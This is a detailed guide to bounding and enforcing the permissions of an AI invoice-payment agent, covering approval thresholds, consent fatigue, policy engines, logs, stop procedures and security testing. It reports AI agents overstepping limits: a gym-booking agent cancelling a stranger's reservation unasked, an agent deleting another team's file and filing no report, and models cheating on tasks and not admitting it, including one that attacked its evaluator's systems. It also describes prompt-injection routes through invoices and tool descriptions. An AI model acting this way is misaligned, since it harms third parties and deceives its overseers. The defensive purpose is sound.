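The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend classifying actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility. The four questions leave out likelihood, which helps predict accidental mistakes but is hard to estimate when an attacker chooses when to act. The agencies also want the system's designers or operators, never the agent, to decide which actions need approval. If the invoice agent could decide which invoices were unusual enough to show a clerk, an attacker could use a hidden instruction to tell it that none were.

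For the invoice agent, the result might be:

| Action | Can the company undo it? | Money at stake | Outside effect | New commitment | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up a purchase order | Nothing to undo | None | No | No | Allow |
| Send a standard reply to a supplier | No | None | Slight | No | Allow |
| Pay a matching invoice of up to £2,000 | With difficulty | Low | Yes | No | Allow with notice |
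| Pay a matching invoice of more than £2,000 | With difficulty | High | Yes | No | Ask |
| Pay a new vendor, or one whose bank details have changed | With difficulty | Any | Yes | Possibly | Ask |
| Change a vendor's bank details | Yes, until a payment goes out | High | Yes | No | Forbid |
| Renew a subscription or sign a contract | With difficulty | Often low | Yes | Yes | Forbid |

The agent may tell a clerk that the document-signing subscription is about to lapse, and the clerk can then renew it in the usual way. The company loses little by forbidding the agent to renew it, because matching invoices never requires the agent to sign anything.

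The payments are harder to sort. Bank transfers are difficult to reverse, so if every irreversible action needed human approval, someone would have to approve all 2,000 invoices a month. The £2,000 threshold is a business decision about how large a mistaken payment the company can absorb.

A delay makes the notice more useful. If the payment system holds small payments until the next afternoon and shows the accounts team a list in the morning, a clerk can still remove one. Without the delay, the clerk learns about a payment only after it has gone.

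The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners are more cautious. They advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and to require human approval before any high-impact action. Under that advice, a company that counts every supplier payment as high-impact would have a person approve each one.

### The gym booking

A gym-booking incident in August 2026 shows what can happen when nobody has decided which actions an agent may take without asking. The user, whom the Australian broadcaster ABC called Andrew, was fourth on a waiting list and asked his agent, OpenClaw, whether it could move him to the top.

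The agent replied that the booking system did not check who was cancelling a reservation, and that it had tested this by removing the person in first place. "So you've moved from #4 to #3 already," it added (Schneier, 2026, *AI Genie in the Wild*). Andrew asked it to reverse the cancellation, but it could not put the person back on the list (Information Age, *AI agent hacks gym to book workout*).

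Andrew had asked for a better place on the list, or at least whether he could have one. The agent treated a question about what was possible as an instruction and removed a stranger to get him the place. The Australian Signals Directorate noted that he had not approved the removal.

Cancelling someone else's reservation affects an outsider and may be impossible to undo, so it belongs under *forbid*. The agent made the cancellation and then learned that it could not reverse it, so people have to determine in advance which actions are reversible, and treat an action as irreversible if they don't know.

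The story comes from Andrew, who works for a company that sells AI products, and Information Age reports that many readers doubted it. Accounts also differ on whether the agent booked weeks or months ahead. OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger, told Information Age that the latest models from the top laboratories usually refuse such actions. A company could not rely on those refusals to limit payments, because the limit has to hold every time.

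### Counting the approvals

The manufacturer's 2,000 invoices a month divide as follows:

| Invoices | Number a month | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Up to £2,000, with a known vendor and unchanged bank details | 1,880 | The payment system, by fixed rules |
| Over £2,000 | 100 | A person |
| Others with a new vendor or changed bank details | 20 | A person |

That makes 120 approvals a month, or about 5.5 a day over 22 working days. A manager with an hour a day for approvals could spend 11 minutes on each, which is enough time to phone the supplier to confirm a change of bank details. If every invoice needed approval, there would be about 91 a day, and the manager would have only 40 seconds for each.

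The £2,000 threshold applies to each payment separately, so a thief could still take £100,000 by submitting fifty invoices for £2,000 each. The company therefore also caps the total paid without approval at £40,000 a day. A fraud that goes unnoticed for two days can then cost at most £80,000. The actual loss would probably be smaller, since each payment still has to match an order and go to the account in the vendor record.

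The £80,000 figure depends on how the payment system calculates the daily total. If the total resets at midnight, a fraud that runs for 48 hours from noon on Monday spans three calendar days and could cost £120,000. Counting payments over the previous 24 hours instead keeps the maximum loss at £80,000.

The system also needs one combined limit for all its agents, because separate limits add up. Willison quotes a Bloomberg report that Uber limits each employee to $1,500 a month for each AI coding tool, and that spending on one tool doesn't count towards the limit for another. An employee with three tools can therefore spend $4,500 a month. Likewise, two invoice agents with separate daily limits of £40,000 could pay out £80,000 in a day.

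A cap that is too low blocks legitimate payments. About 85 small invoices arrive per working day, so they have to average less than about £470 to stay under the £40,000 cap. The company should check this against last year's payments, including the busiest days, before setting the cap.

The manufacturer can now fill in four more rows of its boundary specification:

| Field | Entry | Enforced by |
|---|---|---|
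| Permitted actions | Look up records; send standard replies; request payments; pay matching invoices of up to £2,000 | The accounting, mail and payment systems |
| Forbidden actions | Change vendor records; sign or renew contracts | The accounting system, which gives the agent no write access; the payment system, which holds invoices on subscription and contract orders |
| Approval gates | The finance manager decides on payments over £2,000, new vendors and changed bank details | The payment system |
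| Runtime limits | £40,000 of unapproved payments in any 24 hours; further requests wait for a person | The payment system |

### Consent fatigue

A company that approves all 91 invoices a day to be safe risks consent fatigue, NIST's term for what happens when people face so many requests for permission that they stop reading them. NIST compares it to a known attack on logins, in which a thief with a stolen password sends prompts to the victim's phone until the victim taps "approve". An agent that asks too often can likewise get its user into the habit of approving.

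NIST adds that this reflex undermines accountability. The log shows that the finance manager approved a payment, but the manager never really considered it.

The best measurements come from coding agents. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of requests to run a command or take a similar step. Most of these requests are probably harmless, so the high approval rate alone doesn't prove that users are careless.

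Anthropic also ran a more direct test, in which a research vendor had 1,053 paid testers use the agent and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. They refused about 17% of the commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests.

The testers were working in a test environment with none of their own code at risk, so they may have been less careful than usual. Low stakes do not explain the fall from 17% to 5%, because the stakes were the same throughout the session, but the testers who got through 50 requests may have clicked faster from the start. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to publish the result, since it was promoting an automatic alternative.

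*Habituation at the Gate* found a similar trend in people who review code written by agents. The study covered more than 11,000 reviews, according to *Why Human Approval Often Degrades into a Rubber Stamp* (2026). As reviewers gained experience with the agents, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and they wrote 22% fewer comments.

Many users stop approving actions one by one. Anthropic found that 25% of interactive sessions start with permission requests switched off. In an earlier Anthropic study, new users of the coding agent auto-approved every action in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%, according to Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion*.

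However, experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, as Blockchain News reports from the same study. They seem to have switched from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in. This suits software, where a programmer can usually restore the previous version, but it would suit payments much less well, particularly at night when nobody is watching.

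None of these studies tested someone who approves five or six payments a day. At that rate, the manager might stay alert for years, or might get used to the supplier names and stop checking. The company can find out by occasionally adding a false invoice to the queue.

### Fewer and better requests

One remedy is to ask less often. Anthropic replaced most approval requests in its coding agent with a classifier, a model that checks each action and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment. The classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the experiment. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in one session, the agent resumes asking the user.

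Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the classifier. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users chose their own mode and a model graded the harm. An improved version of the classifier still missed 7% of attacks by the safety company Apollo Research. Anthropic recommends that people keep reviewing high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

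The invoice agent can get most of this benefit without a classifier. Its payment system can check an amount, an order and a bank account using fixed rules, which removes 1,880 requests a month and leaves the 120 that need judgement.

Another remedy is for the user to approve a set of actions before the agent starts, as in the "flight plans" that NIST mentions. Anthropic's users rejected 39% of the plans the coding agent proposed, compared with 3% of individual requests. Some of them probably wanted the software built differently, so the gap overstates how much more carefully they checked for danger, but it does show that they read the plans.

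For the manufacturer, a plan could be a list of the morning's large payments. The manager can compare them and notice, say, two invoices from the same supplier for the same amount. Approval should cover only the payments on the list, with no changes. The list can still include a fraudulent payment, because the agent reads the invoices before it draws up the plan.

The wording of each request matters as well. OpenAI advises showing the approver the proposed effect, the affected resource and the destination, and not just the name of a familiar service. Compare two requests for the same payment:

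- *Invoice agent wants to use the payments tool. Allow?*
- *Pay £8,400 to Northfield Steel for order 1187. The bank account changed on 2 December. The company has already paid £8,400 against this order.*

The second request gives the manager two reasons to stop. AWS also says that when an agent escalates a decision, it should explain what it tried, why it is uncertain and which options it recommends. These explanations save the manager time, but a hidden instruction in the invoice could influence them. The payment system should therefore take the amount, account and payment history from its own records, and show the agent's explanation separately.

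A clear request might have helped at the gym, too. Andrew could easily have approved "call the booking service" but would have been less likely to approve "remove another customer from the waiting list".

An approval should also expire. OpenAI prefers time-limited grants to permanent extensions of an agent's authority, and would reassess the task after each approved exception. In practice, many users choose permanent approvals. Anthropic found that 62% of users had either switched off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for commands at least once. If the finance manager could click "don't ask again" for a new vendor, a thief would only need the manager to approve one small invoice.

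### Earning more autonomy

A company that wants to loosen the limits once the agent has a good record can use the promotion rules in the Agentic Trust Framework. An agent must spend at least two weeks as an Intern, four as a Junior and eight as a Senior before moving up from each level. People must also have accepted more than 95% of its recommendations before it can become a Senior. Every promotion requires that the agent has had no critical incidents, and other conditions include security checks, evidence of business value and sign-off by named stakeholders. A significant incident automatically demotes a Principal, the level above Senior.

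The Cloud Security Alliance describes the 95% figure as an acceptance rate in one place and as accuracy in another. They are different measurements. Suppose a share *e* of the agent's recommendations are wrong, and the approver rejects a share *c* of the wrong ones and none of the right ones. Then

acceptance rate = 1 − *e* × *c*.

A careful approver who catches every mistake will accept 95% of the recommendations only if the agent is wrong no more than 5% of the time. A less careful one lets a much worse agent reach the same rate:

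| Share of mistakes the approver catches | Highest error rate at which acceptance reaches 95% |
|---|---|
| 100% | 5% |
| 50% | 10% |
| 13.6%, as in Anthropic's experiment | 37% |
| 5%, as after 50 requests | 100% |

If the approver is as tired as the testers were after 50 requests, an agent that is wrong every time will still have 95% of its recommendations accepted. The last two rows are only an illustration, because approving invoices is different from approving commands, but they show that a high acceptance rate can come from either a good agent or a tired approver. To find out which, the company can have a second person check a random sample of the accepted invoices without seeing the agent's recommendation.

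The rule on incidents has a similar weakness. In eight weeks the invoice agent would handle about 3,600 invoices. If none of them led to a critical incident, the company could be 95% confident, by a standard statistical rule, that the true rate is below about 1 in 1,200. At 2,000 invoices a month, that could still mean one or two critical incidents a month. The calculation also assumes that the company noticed every incident and that the future will resemble the past. The second assumption may fail if a thief waits until the limits are looser.

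These weaknesses matter less if the company expands the agent's autonomy one action at a time. It could raise the threshold from £2,000 to £3,000 for suppliers it has paid for years, while keeping the £40,000 cap and still requiring the manager's approval for new vendors and changed bank details. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend being ready to reverse such steps after failures, and AWS suggests having the system tighten the limits automatically when the agent behaves abnormally.

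Some actions should stay off limits to the agent no matter how good its record is, because a trial period may never test them. The framework's three minimum periods total fourteen weeks, so an annual subscription renewal will probably not come up in that time.

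## Enforcing the limits while the agent runs

Some actions stay forbidden however good the invoice agent's record is, so something has to block them whenever the agent attempts them. The easiest option is to instruct the model not to take them. Models follow most instructions, but they break enough of them that a company should not rely on an instruction to protect its bank account.

### How often agents break rules

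Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public set of safety tests that opened in December 2026, includes a "reward hacking" score for 20 models. The score is the share of runs in which an agent cheated on an ordinary task, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%, and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) lists Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash as the worst, at 62.8%.

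Cheating here covers tampering with whatever scores the work, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. In one scenario Faisal describes, an agent had to free up space in a shared store of build files. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report.

Even the best model on the tracker does not score zero. At these rates, the invoice agent would misbehave on 16 of its 2,000 invoices a month with that model and on 1,256 with the worst. These figures are only an illustration, because Gray Swan did not test invoice matching and most invoices probably offer no shortcut worth taking.

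The UK's AI Security Institute tested models under something closer to an explicit prohibition. In the tests described in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, a model had to find a hidden string of characters in a simulated computer system while keeping to a stated scope and a set of rules. Every model tried to cheat in some runs, and more capable models did so no more or less often, so a company can't count on the next model to solve the problem. Some models considered in their written reasoning whether a step would be cheating and then took it, so a clearer instruction would not have helped in those cases.

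How often an agent cheats also depends on what else it sees. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran experiments on about 20,000 agents built on six leading models. When agents knew that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, and had no teammates' work to look at, 33% cheated. Among agents that had seen a teammate's cheat succeed, 94% did. A company that tests an agent alone may therefore greatly underestimate how often it will cheat in a team.

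### The reference monitor

In a 1972 study for the US Air Force, James Anderson described what he called a reference monitor, a component that allows or refuses every request a program makes for data or another resource. To be dependable, it has to meet three conditions: the program cannot skip it, the program cannot alter it, and it is small enough for people to examine and test thoroughly.

The first condition is complete mediation, a design principle from Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 tutorial. It means that the system checks every access to every object. Another of the tutorial's principles, fail-safe defaults, means that the system denies a request unless a rule permits it. Engineers usually call this "default deny".

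An instruction in a prompt fails all three of Anderson's conditions. The model may not follow it, injected text can override it, and nobody can examine a large model thoroughly enough to know when either will happen. The check has to happen at an enforcement point, a component outside the model that allows or blocks requested actions.

### One payment request

Suppose Northfield Steel sends the manufacturer an invoice for £3,150 against order 1192. The request to pay it passes through six components:

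1. **Harness.** The model proposes the payment. The harness turns the text into a request and attaches the agent's token. The request has no field for a bank account, so the agent cannot supply one.
2. **Gateway.** This is the only route from the harness to the company's systems. It checks the token and rejects any tool or field that it does not recognise.
3. **Policy check.** The gateway passes the request to a policy engine, a program that applies written rules. The engine looks up the order, the deliveries and past payments in the accounting system, whatever the agent has written about them.
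4. **Approval.** The amount is over £2,000, so the request waits for the finance manager. The approval covers this order, amount and bank account, and lapses at the end of the day.
5. **Credential broker.** The broker holds the credentials for the payment system. Once it has the approval, it issues one that works for this payment only, and gives it to the gateway. The harness never holds it.
6. **Payment system.** It checks the credential, applies the policy again to current records, and queues the payment. If somebody changed Northfield's bank details while the request was waiting, the system refuses and the manager has to look again.

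The policy itself can be short:

```
Request r from invoice-agent: pay r.amount against r.order

matches(r):  r.order is open
             and r.amount + already_paid(r.order)
                 <= value_delivered(r.order)

routine(r):  r.amount <= £2,000
             and the vendor is known, with unchanged bank details
             and r.amount + unapproved_last_24_hours()
                 <= £40,000

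1. DENY   if invoice-agent is halted
2. DENY   if r.order is for a subscription or contract
3. ALLOW  if matches(r) and routine(r)
4. ASK    if matches(r)
5. DENY
```

The engine checks the rules in order and applies the first one that matches. Northfield's invoice doesn't meet rule 3 because of its amount, so rule 4 applies. Rule 2 applies to the renewal of the document-signing subscription, and a clerk deals with it. Rule 5 is the default deny, which blocks anything the earlier rules don't cover.

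The gateway checks requests against the policy so that bad ones are stopped before they take up the manager's time. The payment system runs the policy again to cover requests that arrive by another route and facts that change during the wait. If the company could run only one of these checks, it should keep the one in the payment system.

### Where to put the checks

| Place | What it can see | What it misses |
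|---|---|---|
| Harness | The instructions, the conversation and every tool call | Anything that code started by the agent does by itself |
| Tool gateway | The agent, tool and inputs of each call | Calls that go round it; what the agent read elsewhere |
| Resource, such as the payment system | The real records, and every request whatever its source | Why the agent is asking, and what it did in other systems |
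| Sandbox | Files, programs and settings on the machine | The meaning of a permitted call; code running elsewhere |
| Network | Destinations and the volume of traffic | Usually the content, which is encrypted; misuse of a permitted destination |

The harness has the most context but the least independence, because a flaw in it may also give the agent control of the check. The payment system has the least context, so it can't detect that an invoice contained a hidden instruction, but it is the most independent, because no text in an invoice can change how it adds up past payments.

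The places where limits are enforced also depend on one another. The agent can bypass the gateway unless the network blocks every other connection from the harness to the payment system. The broker also helps, because an agent that found another route would arrive without a credential. Neither the network block nor the broker stops a misled agent from sending a plausible request through the gateway, so the payment system needs its own records to check requests against.

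### Permissions checked only at start-up

A correctly placed check can still run too seldom. In the support-ticket scenario from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, the compromised scheduling component got as far as it did because the agent relied on authorisation decisions stored at start-up. In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder advised scepticism towards any design that saves time by remembering the result of a check, because the remembered result must be updated whenever the authority changes.

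The check on each request has to use facts about that request, such as whether the customer whose account the component is trying to change has an open ticket. The organisation had granted broad access at the start, so repeated checks against that unchanged grant alone would have given the same result. Checking each request also lets a revocation take effect at once.

The invoice agent's ten-minute tokens are also remembered decisions. The company accepts that a decision to let the agent read purchase orders may be up to ten minutes out of date, but it doesn't accept that delay for payments, so the payment system looks everything up again for each payment.

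### AgentBound: permissions for tool servers

Many companies connect agents to tools through Model Context Protocol (MCP) servers written by third parties. These servers often run on the agent's machine with all of the user's permissions. *AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) runs each server in a sandbox that allows only the access the server has declared, much as Android does with phone apps.

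Each server comes with a manifest, a short file that describes the server's purpose and lists the capabilities it needs. These are chosen from a fixed set, which includes reading files, reading environment variables (settings that often include passwords and keys) and making network connections. When the agent starts the server, the user narrows each capability, for example to read-only access to one folder or connections to one web address. If the agent asks for a permission that the manifest does not cover, the system aborts.

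AgentBound enforces the limits with a container, an isolated environment that starts with no access to the user's files or settings. It adds the approved folders and variables, installs the server's software, looks up the IP addresses of the approved sites, and then blocks all other traffic. The network is still open during installation, which a malicious installer could presumably exploit. Access to devices such as cameras is so far all or nothing.

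Few existing servers have manifests, so the researchers had language models write them from the source code. One model produced five drafts for each server and a second merged them. They did this for 296 popular servers, then tested the results in two ways:

- They sent 96 manifests to the servers' developers. About three-quarters did not reply. The paper's headline accuracy of 80.9% appears to rest on 17 acceptances and four rejections, which is a small sample, and developers who reply may differ from those who don't.
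- Two of the researchers wrote manifests for 48 servers by hand. The generated versions matched on 787 of 816 entries, or 96.4%. This figure is a little generous, because the generator gets credit for every capability that it rightly leaves out. By a stricter count, 28 of the 48 manifests were identical.

Of the 29 mismatches, 23 were capabilities that the generator had missed. Under default deny, a missing capability breaks the server, so somebody notices. The other six were unnecessary capabilities, which are worse for security because the server still works and the error is easy to miss. One developer, for example, pointed out that his server used only web services and did not need to read files.

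Of the attacks that Bühler and colleagues tried, AgentBound blocked those that needed access beyond the declared permissions. A server posing as a Google Maps tool switched to the attacker's address while running, and the container refused the connection. The researchers also wrote a server to steal a private login key. It could not send the key out once they blocked its network access, and could not read the key once they restricted its file access.

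AgentBound did not stop attacks that used permitted access. In one attack, a clock server's description contained an instruction to redirect cryptocurrency transfers made with a different tool. The clock server itself did nothing forbidden, and the transfer tool contacted a service it was allowed to contact. AgentBound also missed a database attack on a chat server that needed access to its database. On ten deliberately vulnerable servers from a public challenge, it blocked the attacks on six, failed on three, and blocked only some forms of attack on the tenth.

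The container added roughly 90 to 430 milliseconds when a server started. After that, it added less than a millisecond to each operation on average, which is too little to notice when a model takes seconds to answer.

The invoice agent's document reader would suit this treatment. It has to open one attachment and does not need network access. Without that access, a compromised reader could return false figures but could not send anything out.

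### Flaws in the harness

If the harness is itself an enforcement point, its own bugs matter. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes*, collected the public security advisories for OpenClaw, the agent from the gym-booking story, between the end of January and mid-May 2026. There were 602. The researchers could recover the vulnerable source code for 446 of them, which divide as follows:

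| Severity | Advisories |
|---|---|
| Critical | 12 |
| High | 134 |
| Medium | 250 |
| Low | 50 |

The most common type, with 77 cases, was authorisation bypass, in which a caller gets past a check that should have stopped them. Another 31 cases let someone reach files outside the intended folder, and 30 let someone run commands. In one case the software copied a folder's name straight into the agent's standing instructions, so anyone who could name a folder could give the agent instructions.

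These numbers come from one popular project that many people examine, so they are of little use for comparing OpenClaw with other harnesses. Another product may have no published advisories because no one has looked for vulnerabilities. Zhang and colleagues identify a more general cause. Every part of such a program runs with the user's full rights, so no internal barrier contains a mistake in any one part.

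Automatic scanners miss many flaws, and adding rules written for agents can produce many false warnings. Two widely used scanners flagged 21.7% and 13.8% of the 217 most recent flaws. With rules written for agents, they flagged 66.8% and 75.1%, though a flaw counted as found if the scanner flagged anything in a file that the fix changed. On the current OpenClaw code, each scanner produced more than 3,000 warnings with the new rules. The researchers checked 50, and six were real.

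That code contains more than 16,000 files. Anderson wanted a monitor small enough to examine thoroughly, and any harness this size is too large for that. By contrast, the invoice policy fits on half a page, and a finance manager could read it.

### When permitted actions add up

The checks described so far each apply to a single request. But reading a confidential document and then emailing an outsider can amount to a leak, even if the agent is allowed to do both. Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, argues that ordinary policy engines cannot catch this because they retain nothing between requests. The network, identity, device and data systems each work from partial information, and an action can pass the checks in all four and still exceed the authority anyone gave the agent.

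Tallam's design puts the decision in one place, called the reasoning plane. It considers who delegated what to whom, the agent's plan, what has happened in the session and what it decided earlier. The four existing systems then carry out its decision. A rule can therefore depend on history: once an agent has read confidential material, it may not write to outsiders for the rest of the session. (Data labels do a similar job by following each piece of data instead of the session.)

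Besides allowing or refusing a request, the reasoning plane can pause the agent, escalate to a person, narrow the agent's permissions, modify the request, defer it until some condition holds, or roll back a completed action. For instance, if the invoice agent opened a restricted order, the system could let it finish matching the invoice but take away its ability to send replies.

The plan seems the weakest of these inputs because it comes from the model, and a misled model may produce a plan that looks innocent. A history recorded by the gateway and the payment system is harder to fake. The evidence for the design is limited. Tallam built and tested the core of the policy engine, which narrowed delegated authority correctly in every trial and took less than ten microseconds per decision. Tallam argues for the design's safety properties but does not formally prove them, and leaves testing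 with a live agent to future work.

*VeriWeave Govern* takes a more cautious approach to single decisions. Mohsenzadegan, Tavakkoli and Kyamakya (2026), in *VeriWeave Govern*, define the outcome for a proposed action like this:

- **deny**, if any matching rule denies it;
- otherwise **review**, if any matching rule requires a person, if required evidence is missing, or if no rule matches;
- otherwise **allow**.

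The order of the rules makes no difference, unlike in the manufacturer's policy, where swapping rules 2 and 3 would let small subscription renewals through. Evidence must also be of the right type. If a payment requires a delivery record from the warehouse, ten emails from the supplier do not replace it.

In 60,000 synthetic cases, VeriWeave approved nothing that it should have stopped. Without the evidence requirement, it wrongly approved 28.7% of the cases. The answer key followed the same principles as VeriWeave, so the test mainly confirms that VeriWeave does what its designers intended.

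In a smaller test, two people independently labelled 150 constructed cases based on EU and Austrian regulations. VeriWeave agreed with them on 80% of the cases, as did two general-purpose policy engines, Open Policy Agent and Cedar. All 30 of VeriWeave's errors were requests for review that the people thought unnecessary, and these held up more than a third of the 80 cases they would have allowed. At that rate, a company's approvers would soon tire. Gemma 4 31B, a language model, agreed with the people on 97.3% of cases and also made no unsafe approvals. However, it was not tested on the synthetic attacks, so the result doesn't show that it would resist someone trying to mislead it.

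VeriWeave's formula doesn't include the agent's earlier actions, so it would catch a forbidden sequence only if something else supplied the history. In a light-load test, a full check through its web service, including the log entry, took about 10 milliseconds on average, so saving time is a poor reason to reuse a decision made at start-up.

The manufacturer can also set limits on rates and totals, which are simpler than limits on sequences. Each run handles one invoice, so the gateway can accept only one payment request per run. A limit of 30 tool calls per run would stop an agent stuck in a loop.

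Totals need some care:

- **Simultaneous requests.** Suppose the company has paid £38,000 without approval in the past 24 hours, and two requests for £1,500 arrive together. Each fits under the £40,000 cap, but the pair does not. The payment system has to reserve the first amount before it checks the second.
- **Split invoices.** A supplier could bill an £8,400 order as five invoices of £1,680, and the finance manager would never see any of them. Applying the £2,000 threshold to the total paid without approval on each order would catch this, at the price of some extra approvals when a supplier really does deliver in parts.
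- **Resets.** If the harness keeps the count, a new session starts again from zero. The payment system should keep it.

### Logs and alarms

The enforcement points should write the log, because an agent's own account is unreliable. AISI found that models did not consistently admit to cheating when asked, and described what they had done as wrong less than half the time. Each entry should include the request, the agent, the person it acted for, the decision and the rule behind it. The log should also include refused requests, since a burst of them is often the first sign that someone is probing the limits.

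A thief who gets into the system may edit the log afterwards. VeriWeave makes this easier to detect by giving each record a fingerprint that also covers the one before it:

hᵢ = SHA-256(hᵢ₋₁ ∥ Rᵢ)

Here Rᵢ is the new record, hᵢ₋₁ is the previous fingerprint, and SHA-256 is a standard function whose output changes completely if the input changes at all. Altering one record invalidates every later fingerprint. Mohsenzadegan and colleagues note that someone who controls the whole store could recalculate all the fingerprints, so the company should regularly copy the latest one outside the store.

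Anomaly detection compares the log with the agent's normal behaviour. The invoice agent does much the same thing about 95 times a day, so odd behaviour should stand out, such as lookups for a supplier that has not written, a run of refusals, or a payment request with no lookup before it. An agent with more varied work would be harder to monitor. AISI uses a language model to review its test records, and treats the counts as minimums because the reviewer misses some cases.

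An incident at AISI shows how alarms and limits work together. The institute had set up one test incorrectly, making it impossible to solve. The model kept trying, and eventually wrote and ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into the institute's own test systems. A security alert notified staff of the attempt, which did no damage because the targeted systems were secure. A sandbox around the model could not have contained code already running elsewhere.

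### Stopping the agent

When an alarm goes off, someone has to end the agent's task and revoke its credentials, which keep working after the task ends. The thieves who used Drift's stolen tokens to export customer records did not need Drift's software, so switching it off would not have kept them out.

Revoking the agent's credentials without ending its task is also not enough. The agent can still use whatever it has already read, save notes to its memory and try any connection that doesn't need a credential. Payments it queued earlier will still go out.

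The manufacturer therefore stops its agent in this order:

1. The payment system refuses new requests from the agent and holds its queued payments. This comes first because money is the hardest thing to get back.
2. The token service and the credential broker revoke what they have issued and stop issuing more.
3. The harness ends the run, after saving a copy of its state for investigators.
4. Staff check that the document reader has stopped too, and inspect the agent's memory before anyone restarts it.

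An agent that restarts with its old memory may repeat whatever made the company stop it. In Vaid's experiments, agents that had seen an accepted cheat moved on to a new problem with an empty shared record, and 70% of them cheated again. Among agents without that experience, 32% cheated.

The specification gains a fuller entry for runtime limits and a new one for stopping:

| Field | Entry | Enforced by |
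|---|---|---|
| Runtime limits | One payment request and 30 tool calls per run; £40,000 of unapproved payments in any 24 hours | The gateway; the payment system |
| Stop procedure | The finance manager or the security team can halt the agent. Payments stop first, then credentials, then the run. | The payment system; the token service and credential broker; the harness |

### Harm within the rules

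None of these checks can recognise a harmful use of a permission that the company was right to grant, but better limits can make such harm less likely. The agent that deleted another team's 9,100 MB file presumably had permission to delete files from the shared store, since clearing space was its task. If a rule had restricted it to deleting its own team's files, the store could have blocked the deletion. But the rule would still have allowed the agent to delete a file that its own team needed.

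The same thing can happen with invoices. Suppose a warehouse clerk works with a dishonest supplier and records a delivery of brackets that never arrived. The invoice matches the order and the delivery record, the vendor is known, the bank details have not changed, and the amount is £1,900. The agent and the payment system both act correctly in paying it, because the request passes every check. The checks only compare the request with the company's records, and the delivery record is false. The caps limit how much the clerk and supplier can take in a day, but to discover the fraud, someone has to count the brackets in the warehouse.

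## Testing the limits and deciding the security review

The fraud with the missing brackets would succeed even if every control on the invoice agent worked perfectly. A security review has to establish whether the controls work and whether the company can accept the losses they wouldn't prevent. The reviewer should not have built the agent or stand to lose anything if it launches late.

A review has five steps:

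1. Compare the boundary specification with the live configuration.
2. Ask for the evidence behind each limit.
3. Test the limits.
4. Approve the agent, approve it with conditions, or reject it.
5. Record what would reopen the decision.

### Comparing the document with the systems

The specification records what somebody intended. To find out what the agent can actually do, the reviewer exports the permissions of `invoice-agent` from the accounting, mail and payment systems, along with the list of tools that the gateway accepts. If S is the set of permissions in the specification and G is the set that the systems grant, the reviewer looks for two kinds of difference:

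- **G ∖ S** is access that the agent has but the document leaves out, which usually means implicit access.
- **S ∖ G** is access that the document lists but the systems refuse. The agent will fail at part of its task, and somebody may fix that in a hurry by granting too much.

Suppose an administrator put the agent's account in the same group as the clerks, which lets the agent edit vendor records. Under the specification, the agent has no write access to the accounting system, and both the owner and the developers believed this was the case. Someone comparing the export with the specification would find the mistake in minutes.

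The reviewer then asks for evidence that each limit works. NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), the catalogue of controls that US federal agencies use, separates the strength of a control from confidence in it. For the £2,000 threshold, a sentence in a design document gives little confidence. The rule in the payment system's settings gives more, and a log entry showing that the system held a request for £2,000.01 gives more still. If nothing outside the model enforces a limit, the reviewer should treat the limit as an instruction, however well the agent has followed it so far.

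### Testing the fixed rules

To check the payment system's rules without involving the model, a tester can use the agent's credential to send requests directly to the enforcement point. This covers the worst case, in which an attacker controls every request the agent makes.

| Request | Correct result |
|---|---|
| Pay £2,000.00 on a matching invoice from a known vendor | Allowed |
| Pay £2,000.01 on the same terms | Waits for the finance manager |
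| Pay £300 against a subscription order | Refused |
| Two payments of £1,500 at the same moment, with £38,000 already paid in the past 24 hours | One allowed, one waits |
| Change a vendor's bank details | Refused |
| Look up a competitor's order during the bracket supplier's run | Refused |
| Use a token that expired a minute ago | Refused |
| Send a payment request directly to the payment system, bypassing the gateway | Refused |

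Luong Tuan and Sanyal generate test cases just above and just below each numerical threshold, which catches code that uses "less than" instead of "at most". They also pair each case that should fail with one that should succeed, because a payment system that refused everything would pass a test made up only of forbidden requests.

A fixed rule produces the same result for the same request, so one test of each case is usually enough until somebody changes the software or its settings. The simultaneous payments are an exception because the result depends on timing, so the tester should repeat that case many times.

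The tester should also repeat the most important requests on the live system, because companies configure their test copies differently. Luong Tuan and Sanyal's own deployment gate, for example, is active in production but switched off in development and in staging, the copy of a system that developers use for trials. A dummy supplier whose bank account belongs to the company makes these live tests safe.

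The tests themselves may be faulty. Luong Tuan and Sanyal's ontology-based scenarios included a relevant test for 55% of the planted faults but caught 40% of them, though this gap shrank or reversed with two other models. A reviewer can check for the same problem by switching off one rule in a test copy and seeing whether any test fails.

### Testing the model with hostile documents

Tests of the model's behaviour need the whole agent. The tester gives it invoices containing hidden text, such as a line telling the document reader to report a higher amount, and records both what the agent tried to do and what the company's systems let it complete. OpenAI wants incident records to make the same distinction, so that responders can tell a blocked attempt from completed harm. An invented set of results might look like this:

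| Result | Invoices |
|---|---|
| The agent requested the correct amount, or stopped | 291 |
| The agent requested an inflated amount and the payment system refused it | 9 |
| The payment system paid an inflated amount | 0 |

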